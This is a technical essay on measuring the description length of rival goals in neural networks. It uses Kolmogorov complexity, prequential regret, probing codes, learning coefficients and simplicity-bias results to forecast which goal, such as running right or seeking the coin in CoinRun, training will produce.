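Anyone can translate between these languages by replacing RIGHT with MORE COLUMN PLAYER, or COIN with BOTH YELLOW ROUND. Either replacement adds 6 bits each time the word occurs. In a full programming language the extra cost arises only once, because a program can begin by defining the missing words, or even with a complete interpreter for the other language. This is the idea behind the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

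|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x on machine U. The constant depends on the two machines but not on x. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) gives the length of a compiler between the machines as an example of c.

For long strings the constant hardly matters. If c is 500 bits and a string's complexity is a million bits, switching machines changes that complexity by at most 0.05%. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that the constant between Lisp and Python may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

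Goals can be short, however, and comparing two goals doubles the uncertainty. A change of language can lengthen one description by c and shorten the other by c, so the difference can shift by up to 2c. In the example, each length changes by 6 bits and the difference shifts by 12, from 9 bits in favour of moving right to 3 bits in favour of the coin. The theorem guarantees that a ranking stays the same under a change of language only if the two lengths differ by more than 2c.

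For real programming languages, c is much larger than 6. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts Kolmogorov's 1965 argument that reasonable choices of machine should give estimates that agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Even if c were only 100, the theorem would not guarantee that a goal whose description is 200 bits shorter than another's in one language is also shorter in a second language. The phrase "reach the coin" takes only 112 bits as plain text.

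Sterkenburg explains why the same constant can be harmless in one setting and decisive in another. For any two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as the sequences get longer. But if the sequence is fixed first, someone can choose two machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount. A forecaster who chooses a language with two goals already in mind is in this second, less favourable situation.

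One can even rig a language so that the output of a long program has a very short description. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes doing this by copying an existing machine but making the copy run one chosen long program whenever it receives a particular very short one. For this reason, *LT^2C^2* (2013), which deals with short sequences, treats the choice of machine as a fundamental problem.

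Choosing the language before seeing the results prevents the crudest rigging, but it does not determine which honest choice is correct. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which even the difference between an honest choice and a rigged one is hard to define. An unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives 0 for 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken modulo 19 (the remainder after division by 19), fits the same three points and gives 9.

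The obvious guess is one of 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the cubic is one of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, so naming either one within its family takes about 8.5 bits. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, the two cases are formally symmetric apart from an intuitive preference for straight lines, even though the family of cubics looks contrived.

### What "simple" can mean

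Arguments about the goals of AI systems often omit the language in which those goals are described. In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith calls such discussions "problematically vague" and distinguishes three notions of simplicity.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses re-writing simplicity, which is the length of the program produced by rewriting a network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This length depends on the choice of language, up to the constant in the invariance theorem, and Carlsmith is unsure when that constant matters to an argument about goals. Re-writing simplicity also assumes that the network implements something more abstract than its list of weights, since otherwise the program would merely reproduce the network.

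Parameter simplicity is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, that the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers this measure, including for rough estimates of a goal's complexity, because it avoids the arbitrary choice of a programming language. It also measures a resource that training has to work with, since a goal that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other things that earn reward. Carlsmith leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity, which is difficult because one weight may serve several purposes at once.

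Under the trivial definition of simplicity, "simpler" just means "has a higher prior probability". If everyone in a town is equally likely to be the murderer and half of them are men, "the murderer is a man" takes one bit, and "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more. The claim that training favours simple goals is then empty, because it would hold whichever goals training produced. Suppose that 94 of 100 training runs produce an agent that moves right and 6 produce an agent that seeks the coin. Lengths calculated from these frequencies are 0.09 bits for moving right and 4.06 bits for seeking the coin, so the shorter goal is also the more common one. Reversing the frequencies would reverse the lengths, and the shorter goal would still be the more common one.

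Carlsmith uses the term "simplicity realism" for the view that different measures of simplicity all track one objective quantity. If this view were true, the choice among measures would matter less. Carlsmith has the impression that different measures often lead to similar conclusions, but says this could have many explanations and does not assume that simplicity realism is true.

### Every predictor has a code

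Any predictor can trivially be said to prefer simplicity, because it favours whatever is short in the code that its own probabilities define. Sterkenburg therefore argues that advice to prefer simple hypotheses has no content without some guidance on which codes are legitimate. The argument applies to agents too, because an agent's probabilities for its actions also define a code.

Adding that a network approximates Solomonoff's universal predictor does not help. Sterkenburg notes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. One can build the machine so that, within the limit, it emulates only that method.

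A claim of simplicity bias is more informative when the code is chosen independently of the behaviour the claim is supposed to predict, because the claim could then turn out to be false. Sterkenburg accepts, for example, that it is interesting and possibly significant if a network's prior resembles the one defined by a popular compression algorithm.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that any prior can count as a simplicity bias. To address this, they measure length relative to the information a learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with a short command, and a reader who has memorised the play needs only the title. Formally, they give the universal machine an extra tape, called an oracle, that holds all the available information, and they count only the length of the program that uses it. If a more suitable language is available, the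 tape already contains it, so the original choice of machine matters much less.

They prove that, on any data, another predictor can outperform Solomonoff's predictor with this tape added by at most a constant plus the amount of information about those data that the other predictor's code contains and the tape does not. No short program can create such information, so the learner cannot invent a much better predictor.

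For a pretrained network, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the tape may hold the earlier training data or the weights. The goal "reach the coin" would then have a shorter description for a network that already recognises coins than for one that does not. This seems the most sensible choice of language for a system that learns in stages, and it implies that a ranking of goals for a network trained from scratch may not apply to a pretrained one. But the guarantee concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the biases found in networks extend to favouring all short programs, and what this would mean for practical training.

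### Short programs and simple functions

A neural network, together with a little code to run it, is already a program, but the size of that program doesn't distinguish between goals, because all networks with the same architecture and precision are the same size. A network with a million weights at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits whether it runs right or looks for coins.

The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program of any kind that gives the same output as the function for every input. Networks of equal size can compute functions of very different complexity. For example, a network whose weights are all zero has a constant output, which a few bits can describe. Much of a large network can also be redundant, such as neurons that do nothing or weights that repeat a pattern. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, note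 that researchers can often compress networks far below the size that their parameter count suggests.

A system's behaviour in a new situation depends only on the function it computes, so a lookup table and a formula for addition behave identically if they agree on every input. Training, however, adjusts weights, and two networks that compute the same function may respond differently to the same adjustment. A forecaster therefore needs a measure that applies to functions but also reflects how easily the given kind of network can implement them. Several theorems connect functions with their implementations.

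### Looking for the network's own language

Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between small weights and short programs. Let N(f) be the smallest weight norm (a measure of the total size of the weights) with which a network can compute the function f, in units set by the smallest non-zero weight. Then

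N(f) ÷ (K(f) / log₂ K(f)) → 1 as K(f) → ∞

Despite the paper's title, the norm approaches the Kolmogorov complexity divided by its logarithm, not the complexity itself. For a function with a complexity of a million bits, the formula gives a norm of about 50,000 units.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights. Each weight's value takes few bits because the weights have a fixed precision, but its position takes about log₂ N(f) bits. The other half turns a program into a network and stores the program's bits in the positions of the non-zero weights.

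The theorem applies to looped transformers, which run the same layer repeatedly and add to their memory at each step. It concerns the network with the smallest possible norm, and Musat stresses that it does not cover how training proceeds. Musat also looked for a corresponding prior over networks, with negative results so far. If the weights at each network size are drawn independently from a single distribution, then as the networks grow, either almost none have small norms or almost none ever produce any output.

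The theorem has two further problems as a basis for ranking goals. Adding 500 bits to every value of K leaves the limit unchanged, so the theorem holds for every universal machine and cannot identify which language is the network's own. It also gives no guarantee for short programs, because with the matrix sizes specified in the proof, the construction cannot work for programs shorter than about 65,000 bits.

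A much simpler kind of network allows an exact result with no constant. Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), studies a two-layer network with yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each first-layer unit checks for one combination of inputs, such as "input 1 is on and input 3 is off", and the output is yes if any of these combinations is present. (A final switch can reverse the answer.) Logicians call such a list of alternatives a disjunctive normal form, or DNF.

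Mingard proves that these networks and DNF formulas correspond one to one, apart from the order of the units. Each non-zero weight in the first layer corresponds to one occurrence of an input in the formula. The minimum number of these weights needed to compute a function therefore equals the length of its shortest DNF formula, measured in input occurrences.

The same rule can have very different lengths in this language and in Python. One line of Python can test parity, meaning whether an odd number of seven inputs are on. The shortest DNF for parity lists all 64 odd combinations in full, which takes 7 × 64 = 448 mentions of inputs, compared with one mention for "input 1 is on". A forecaster who measured rules in Python would greatly underestimate how complex parity is for this network.

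Mingard does not apply the measure to goals, but a toy version of CoinRun shows how it would rank them. Suppose one input is on when the coin is to the agent's right, and the agent steps right when the output is on and left when it is off. In training, the coin is always to the right. "Always step right" mentions no inputs and "step towards the coin" mentions one, so the proxy, "always step right", is shorter. Now suppose the agent instead steps towards the coin when the output is on and away from it when the output is off. "Step towards the coin" then mentions no inputs, and "always step right" mentions one. The ranking reverses, even though the kind of network and the measure of length are the same, because the meanings of the inputs and outputs are part of the language.

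The exactness of Mingard's result also depends on the small setting. The networks in the thesis have discrete weights and are trained by random sampling and local search, whereas real networks have continuous weights and are ordinarily trained by gradient methods. Finding the shortest DNF is also NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

Shaw and colleagues design a code for transformers that has the guarantees of Kolmogorov complexity. They show how to compile any program, within limits on time and memory, into a transformer's weights. Most of the weights act as a fixed interpreter, and a block of adjustable inputs holds the program. A prior gives the weights for a program of L bits a probability of 2^−L. As the transformer's depth and context grow, the shortest description of any data set under this two-part code comes within a constant of the shortest under any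 other two-part code. They call such a family of codes asymptotically optimal, and they construct another whose length gradient methods can try to minimise.

Designers could use these codes as training objectives, but ordinary training does not use them. Even training that does use one may not find the minimum. In a test on parity, Shaw and colleagues set weights by hand that took about 870 bits to describe, while training from a random start on the same objective ended at 2.8 million bits. The guarantee also leaves a constant unspecified. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that this constant becomes negligible only as data sets grow more complex, and that for a transformer of finite size the guarantee restricts the description lengths of only some of the functions it could compute.

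None of this work ranks concrete goals. The theorems assign lengths to whole functions from inputs to outputs, and for a CoinRun agent that function includes how it recognises enemies and times its jumps. An agent that runs right and an agent that seeks coins may share nearly all of this. In the results for transformers, the unknown constants and the terms that vanish only in the limit could easily exceed the remaining difference in length between the two agents. For now, a forecaster has to choose a measure of description length before training, give a reason why the network's inductive bias should follow it, and check whether the ranking holds under another plausible measure.

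## Measuring description length in a neural network

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so a forecaster who wants a number for a real network needs a substitute. The usable ones measure how many examples a learner needs, how easily a small classifier can read a feature from a network, or how much precision the network's weights require. (Weight norm is easier to compute than any of these, but its proven link to program length says nothing about short programs.)

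The most obvious substitute, a two-part code that sends the weights and then the labels, works badly. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) calculates its length for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. Listing the labels with no model takes 199,000 bits. Sending the weights of a good network at full precision takes more than 8.6 million bits, and specialised compression methods still leave more than 400,000. By this measure the network fails to compress the labels, although it classifies 98.4% of new digits correctly.

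### Prequential codes and regret

A prequential code never sends the weights. The sender and the receiver agree in advance on the architecture, the starting weights, the training algorithm and the random seed. Both have the inputs, and only the sender has the labels. The sender then proceeds as follows:

1. Send the first block of labels as if all K classes were equally likely, at log₂ K bits per label.
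2. Train the network on all the labels sent so far.
3. Encode the next block with the probabilities that this network gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels remain, and add up the bits.

The receiver can train an identical network after each block, and so can decode the next one. With B blocks, the first of which has n₁ labels, the total is

L_preq = n₁ log₂ K + Σ_t Σ_i −log₂ p_t(y_i | x_i)

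where t runs from 1 to B − 1, i runs over the labels in block t + 1, and p_t is the network trained on the first t blocks. For MNIST, Blier and Ollivier's best prequential code took 4,100 bits. By the end of the message the receiver also has everything needed to reproduce the final network.

Some of those bits describe noise that even the final network cannot predict. Subtracting the final network's own loss on the training labels leaves the regret:

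R = L_preq − Σ_i −log₂ p_final(y_i | x_i)

Suppose someone labels 1,600 pictures in two ways, once by the colour of the background and once by the shape of the main object. Each label is a yes or a no. The same learner trains separately on each set of labels, with these invented losses:

| Labels in the block | Labels already seen | Colour, bits per label | Colour, bits for the block | Shape, bits per label | Shape, bits for the block |
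|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.45 | 180 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.06 | 48 | 0.15 | 120 |
| Total | | | 268 | | 655 |

After training on all 1,600 labels, both networks have a loss of 0.05 bits per label, or 80 bits in total. The regret is 188 bits for colour and 575 bits for shape. The shape rule is therefore 387 bits longer in this code, even though the two networks have the same number of weights and fit their labels equally well.

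The difference comes entirely from the speed of learning. Each label contributes to the regret its loss when the sender encoded it, minus the final loss. On a graph of loss against the number of examples, the regret is the area between the curve and its final level. A rule is "simple" in this sense if this learner picks it up from few examples, and Marty and colleagues explicitly adopt that reading.

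Description length depends on the network used to measure it. Blier and Ollivier's code lengths for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changed when they kept the same basic architecture but added altered copies of the training images and a normalisation step. Earlier training can change code lengths far more. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, report that first teaching a language model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, cut the information it needed for a new task by a factor of 10 to 100. A forecaster should therefore measure description length with the network whose goals are in question.

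The choice of blocks also affects the result. In the example, the first block adds 95 bits to both regrets, even if the learner could have found the colour rule after five pictures. Large networks can do worse than guessing when they have seen only a few examples, and the total then takes a long time to recover. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted CIFAR-10 labels better than chance after 1,000 examples but needed 5,000 before its running total fell below that of guessing. Comparisons between rules are safest when they use the same blocks and average the results over several orderings of the data.

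### Regret and the trained weights

Blier and Ollivier interpreted the subtraction as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. However, a prequential message encodes only labels, not weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction to estimate a model's description length, but calls the estimate crude and not rigorous.

Yang and colleagues proved a more exact statement. If training were repeated many times on the same inputs, with new labels from the same source each time, it would produce each set of final weights θ with some probability T(θ). The distribution T defines a code in which θ takes −log₂ T(θ) bits. They showed that, if training is deterministic, the average regret is at least the average length of the trained weights in this code.

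The proof is short. Write y for all the labels together, P(y) for their true probability and T(y | θ) for the probability that the labels were y given that training ended at θ. The theorem assumes that the final network gives the labels a probability of at least T(y | θ). It follows that

R ≥ log₂ [T(y | θ) / P(y)] + log₂ [P(y) / p_preq(y)]

where p_preq(y) is 2^−L_preq, the probability that corresponds to the whole message. By Bayes' rule, the first term is −log₂ T(θ) when training is deterministic. The second is never negative on average, because no code has a shorter average length than the one built on the true distribution. If training involves chance, the first term counts only the bits of θ that depend on the labels.

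The assumption holds when the network nearly fits its labels and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails for a network that underfits, and for one that memorises its labels so thoroughly that no other set would have led to the same weights. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because T has no known formula for realistic training.

For a forecaster, the main weakness is the code, T. It gives short descriptions to whatever weights training often produces, so it comes close to the trivial definition of simplicity, under which the likelier outcome counts as simpler. The theorem links regret only to this code, not to an independent language for goals. Small regret guarantees a short average description, but the average description can also be short when regret is large.

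Yang and colleagues tested whether regret tracks the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. They trained 540 networks on samples of CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size and weight decay, and split each sample into up to 40 growing blocks. Among the networks that fitted their training data well, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap, whether the gap was measured in loss or in errors. Another estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. The correlations for regret also exceeded 0.9 with 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100. Three badly underfitted CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which cannot be a description length.

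This agreement follows partly from the definitions. Regret per example is the average loss on blocks the network had not yet seen, minus the final training loss, and the gap in loss is the loss on unseen test data, minus the same final training loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that prequential losses are in effect estimates of test loss, since each is measured before the network trains on that batch. The result is still useful because it gives an estimate of the gap without any test data. But in both experiments the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the correlations are not evidence about out-of-distribution behaviour.

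The measurement takes a lot of computing time. Measuring a single CIFAR-10 network took 6 to 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so the 540 networks come to roughly 3,200 to 6,500 processor-hours.

Donoway and colleagues change what is subtracted. Their excess description length replaces the final training loss with the final network's loss on n new examples:

EDL = L_preq − n × (test loss per example)

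Regret includes memorised detail, whereas excess description length includes only what carries over to similar data. For example, if a network memorises 1,600 random yes-or-no labels, its prequential code takes about 1,600 bits and its final training loss is near zero, so its regret is about 1,600 bits. If the network is well calibrated, its test loss stays at one bit per label, so its excess description length is about zero. The excess can be negative if the network becomes overconfident.

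### Regret for a single goal

If two goals call for the same actions throughout training, they supply the same labels, so every version of regret has the same value for both on those data. The forecaster has to build data that fit only one goal. Marty and colleagues do this for image features by shuffling all the features except one, and they use the resulting description lengths to forecast which shortcut a classifier will take.

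Description length is harder to measure for agents, because reinforcement learning provides rewards instead of labels, and the agent's own choices determine which data it sees. Donoway and colleagues analyse only supervised training and leave reinforcement learning for later work. One workaround for CoinRun would be to record a player who always runs right and another who always goes for the coin, on levels with the coin in random places, and to measure how quickly the network learns to imitate each. Both players avoid enemies and time their jumps, so much of the description length of those skills should cancel in the comparison. However, this would measure the description length of imitating each player, and learning the same goal from reward might be easier or harder.

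Goals that disagree only in rare situations are also hard to tell apart. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on each example it applies to, but applies to only a fraction π of examples, saves about πΔ bits per example on average. If two goals disagree in one situation in a thousand, and knowing the right goal saves 3 bits there, the average saving is 0.003 bits, which noise between training runs could easily hide. The same disagreement could determine what a deployed system does in an emergency, so the test data should contain many more situations where the goals disagree than ordinary use would.

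### Probing codes

A forecaster may care more about one feature, such as the position of the coin, than about the whole network. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a feature from a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. Researchers used to judge how well a network represented a feature by the probe's accuracy, but a powerful probe can memorise almost any labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, which also accounts for the probe's complexity.

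They measured it in two ways. One was a prequential code with blocks ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. The other was a variational code, which treats the probe's weights θ as uncertain:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E_β[Σ_i −log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights, which the sender and receiver agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E_β is an average over β. The first term measures how far β has moved from α. It is the description length of the probe, and weights that don't need precise values add little to it.

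Their main test used ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the real task, the probe predicted each word's part of speech. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary had the same random tag wherever it appeared, so the probe could succeed only by memorising words. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the prequential code was longer for the random tags, at 302,000 bits compared with 173,000. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly in eight and code length in none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still presents the method as the solution to the problem with accuracy.

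The two codes gave similar lengths in these experiments, but they can differ. On MNIST, Blier and Ollivier's variational code was more than five times as long as their prequential code, even though variational training minimises the variational code's length.

Probing takes little compute, since it needs only a dozen or so training runs of a small classifier. It suits a pretrained network that is about to receive further training. If encoding the direction of travel given the activations takes a few hundred bits and encoding the coin's position takes several thousand, a goal about direction has an initial advantage.

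A probe may be able to read a feature that plays no part in what the network does. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones. A probe on the first random layer still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The description length was greater, at 294,000 bits compared with 192,000, but the untrained layer still contained much of the information. A short description length is therefore evidence that a goal would be easy to build on a feature, but only weak evidence that the network has built one.

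### Volume and the learning coefficient

Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the shortest program for a function, whereas Solomonoff's prior counts all of them. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a measure of simplicity should also count them all. Suppose one function has a single 10-bit program and another has 64 programs of 15 bits each. If we choose each bit of a program by coin flip, the first function has probability 2^−10 and the second has probability 64 × 2^−15, or 2^−9. The second is twice as likely, although its shortest program is 5 bits longer.

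For a neural network, the counterpart of counting programs is measuring the volume of weight settings that do the same job. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, base a two-part code on this idea. If W is the whole space of weights and V(ε) is the volume of the settings whose predictions come within a tolerance ε of the target, the hypothesis cost is

log₂ [Vol(W) / V(ε)]

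A solution that fills a thousandth of the parameter space takes about 10 bits to specify, and one that fills a millionth takes about 20, because specifying a point in a larger region requires fewer digits.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, describes how this volume, V(ε), shrinks as the tolerance ε tightens. Apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance therefore adds about λ bits to the description length.

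Three models, each with two weights w₁ and w₂, show how λ depends on the excess loss. If the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If it is w₁² alone, w₂ is free, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. If it is w₁⁴, the strip is much wider and λ is 1/4. At a tolerance of 2^−20, the models need about 20, 10 and 5 bits respectively, up to a constant. Counting weights would miss this difference because each model has two.

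Urdshals and colleagues prove that with n examples the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, so describing the hypothesis takes about λ log₂ n bits. In a classical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, and the formula reduces to Rissanen's ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. In a neural network, λ can be much smaller, because many combinations of weights can change with little effect on the output. The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one source and that some setting of the network's weights matches that source exactly.

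The quantity that researchers estimate is the local learning coefficient, which describes the region around one trained network w*. The usual procedure starts at w* and takes many small gradient steps with random noise, while a pull towards w* prevents the weights from drifting away. This is called Langevin sampling. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ [average loss along the way − loss at w*]

where β sets the strength of the noise. If the surroundings are flat, the weights can wander without raising the loss much, and λ̂ is small. For a bowl-shaped loss in d dimensions with no pull, the average rise is d/(2nβ), so the formula correctly gives d/2.

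This method needs no retraining, and Urdshals and colleagues applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. As an independent check, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Over a large range of training checkpoints, the precision a model needed rose linearly with its estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98). However, the estimates depend on the sampler's settings, and the true coefficients of large transformers are unknown, so the ranking of two models is probably more reliable than either model's estimate.

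A small learning coefficient can also reflect resistance to error, which may make a program longer. Suppose a machine occasionally misreads a symbol of its program and may read the same symbol many times. If one misreading spoils the output, the symbol can add up to 1/2 to λ. If the output is still correct after s misreadings, the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2). One way to gain this tolerance is to run the computation three times and take a majority vote. This makes the program slower and somewhat longer, but a protected symbol then adds at most 1/3.

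Two programs of equal length that make identical predictions can therefore occupy different volumes of weight space, and Bayesian learning will favour the one with built-in error correction. Similarly, a goal with a shorter description could occupy less volume than a more complicated goal if the network implements the simple goal in a fragile way and the complicated one redundantly. The example is a mathematical construction, and it is unknown whether gradient training favours error-correcting solutions. Some transformers contain backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, which may be an example of training favouring such solutions.

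### A volume bound that holds out of distribution

The learning coefficient measures agreement only on data like the training data, which seriously limits its use for predicting goals. In CoinRun's original training levels, the coin was never behind the agent, so any weights that mattered only in that situation could take any value without raising the loss, and they add nothing to λ. A network that would turn back for the coin and one that would keep running may even belong to the same low-loss region and have the same coefficient.

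A stricter definition of volume removes this problem. Take a network with weights w*, and let V_all(ε) be the volume of the weight settings that agree with it on every possible input, so that the probability they give to any label is within a factor of 2^ε of the probability w* gives. Define its cost as

C(ε) = log₂ [Vol(W) / V_all(ε)]

Now consider a Bayesian learner that starts with all weight settings equally likely and updates after every label. For any sequence of n inputs and labels,

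learner's total loss ≤ total loss of w* + C(ε) + nε

The total loss of such a learner is −log₂ of the probability assigned to all the labels together, averaged over all weight settings. Replacing the contributions from settings outside the agreeing region with zero can only lower that average. Each setting inside the region gives the n labels together at least 2^−nε times the probability that w* gives them. The region makes up a fraction 2^−C(ε) of the space, so the learner's total loss is at most C(ε) + nε bits more than that of w*.

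The argument holds even if the inputs come from different sources and change completely halfway through, as they do when a system leaves training. The bound has the same form as the guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor, with the volume of a region in place of the weight of a program.

The stricter volume also gives rival goals separate description lengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight settings that make the agent run right in every situation fill 2^−20 of the weight space, and those that make it seek the coin in every situation fill 2^−26. If the goals tie throughout training, the data leave the ratio of the two volumes unchanged, so the learner still favours running right by 64 to 1 when training ends. The first separating label that supports the coin then adds about 6 bits to the learner's loss and decides between the two goals in favour of the coin. If all behaviour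 follows the coin goal, the learner's total loss over any sequence is at most 26 bits, ignoring ε.

That guarantee is weaker for a deployed system because it limits total loss for a learner that keeps receiving correct labels. Training on tied data incurs none of the loss from the 6-bit difference between the goals, so that loss is still to come at deployment. A network with fixed weights would keep acting on odds of 64 to 1, because it receives no labels after training. The bound also applies to a Bayesian average over all weight settings, whereas gradient descent produces a single network.

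Several further claims would make the bound more useful, and all of them remain unproved:

- Translating networks into programs should be cheap. A universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate a network, so the program's length should exceed C(ε) by little more than the length of a description of the architecture. This is plausible.
- Translating programs into networks should be cheap too. This is probably false in general, because the bound counts any adjustable family of functions as an architecture, including polynomials. It may hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since both can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory.
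- C(ε) may grow in proportion to log₂(1/ε), with a coefficient of its own that Langevin sampling could estimate. That coefficient should be at least as large as the ordinary one, because agreement on all inputs implies agreement on the training inputs. How much larger it usually is remains open.

The second claim matters most for anyone who ranks goals by program length. In attempts to prove it for transformers, unused weights interfere with the computation, and the program's length ends up multiplied by a constant. A multiplier would scale the difference in length between two goals, whereas an added constant would often cancel. If the multiplier were 3, a 6-bit difference between two programs would become 18 bits in weight space, and odds of 64 to 1 would become about 262,000 to 1.

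In practice, nobody can check agreement on every possible input. A forecaster could instead check the inputs that the system might plausibly receive, including situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behavior. Someone would have to think of those situations, so this measure depends on the list of rival goals as much as the other measures do.

### What each measure can show about two rival goals

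| Measure | What the forecaster does | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | Trains the learner on growing blocks of data that fit one goal, then repeats this for the other | Which goal this learner picks up from fewer examples | Any difference on data where the goals tie, and learning from reward |
| Excess description length | Does the same, but subtracts the loss on new examples | Which goal's data teach the learner more that carries over to similar data | Most of the effect of rare situations, and learning from reward |
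| Probing code | Trains a small classifier on the network's activations | Which goal's main feature is easier to read | Whether the network uses the feature |
| Local learning coefficient | Samples weights around a trained network for each goal | Which network needs less precision to perform well on the training data | Weights that matter only in new situations |
| Volume by agreement on all inputs | Has no practical method yet | Which goal a Bayesian learner would favour after a tie | Whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner |

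## Checking whether training favours short descriptions

A ranking of goals by description length predicts behaviour only if training tends to produce systems with short descriptions. Researchers have tested this premise mainly on small classifiers, because they can count every function that such a classifier might learn. For the premise to hold, random settings of a network's weights would have to compute simple functions more often than complex ones, and training would have to produce the functions that fit the data in roughly the same proportions as random settings do.

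### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting θ of a network's weights to the function f_θ that the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and random weights produce some functions far more often than others. Let P(f) be the probability that the network computes f when its weights are drawn at random from the distribution normally used to start training. P(f) is a share of weight space, like the volumes in the previous section, except that two settings count as the same function only if they give identical outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

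A claim that random networks favour simple functions avoids the trivial definition of simplicity only if it measures complexity independently of P. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took such a claim from earlier work on other kinds of map:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a computable estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f.

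The bound holds because probable functions can be given short codewords. Suppose that the map has a short description. A program containing this description could, given enough time, calculate P for every function and build a prefix code in which f takes about −log₂ P(f) bits. Adding the codeword for f gives a complete program for f. The true complexity K(f) is therefore at most −log₂ P(f) + c, where c covers the map and the code-building instructions. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). The constant a adjusts for the scale of the estimate.

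The map has to be simple, because a map with a long list of specific functions built into it could make complicated functions common. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect this condition to hold, since a network's architecture usually takes few bits to describe compared with the functions it can compute. The argument implies that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple, but it doesn't prove that a network has any bias.

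A function with a short description can still be improbable. Its short program may have nothing to do with the network, and the bound sets only an upper limit on its probability. With a = 1 and b = 0, that limit is about one in a million for a 20-bit function and about one in 10^18 for a 60-bit function, but a particular 20-bit function could still be rarer than a particular 60-bit one.

Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, explain why universal machines don't give simple outputs low probability. Any output with a short program is fairly probable on such a machine, as it is under Solomonoff's prior. A less powerful map may have no efficient way to produce some simple outputs, or no way at all.

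They measured how much this matters in four maps: a very simple computing machine, economic time series, the folding of RNA molecules, and random polynomial curves. For each pair of outputs, they guessed that the simpler one was more probable. The guess was right 78% to 82% of the time when random inputs generated the pairs, and 63% to 80% of the time when they drew pairs evenly from the list of known outputs, against 50% for chance. The 63% came from the simple computing machine, the only map they had sampled thoroughly, and they expect the other figures for evenly drawn pairs are too high. A forecaster's list of rival goals resembles the evenly drawn pairs, because the forecaster did not get the goals by sampling networks.

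*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) explains the difference between the two kinds of pair. If an output's probability is Δ bits below the bound, it can come only from inputs that are compressible by about Δ bits, and such inputs are exponentially rare. Random inputs therefore nearly always produce outputs near the bound. The exceptions are simple patterns that the map is "not good at generating", and we cannot use the bound to identify them in advance.

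### Early tests on networks

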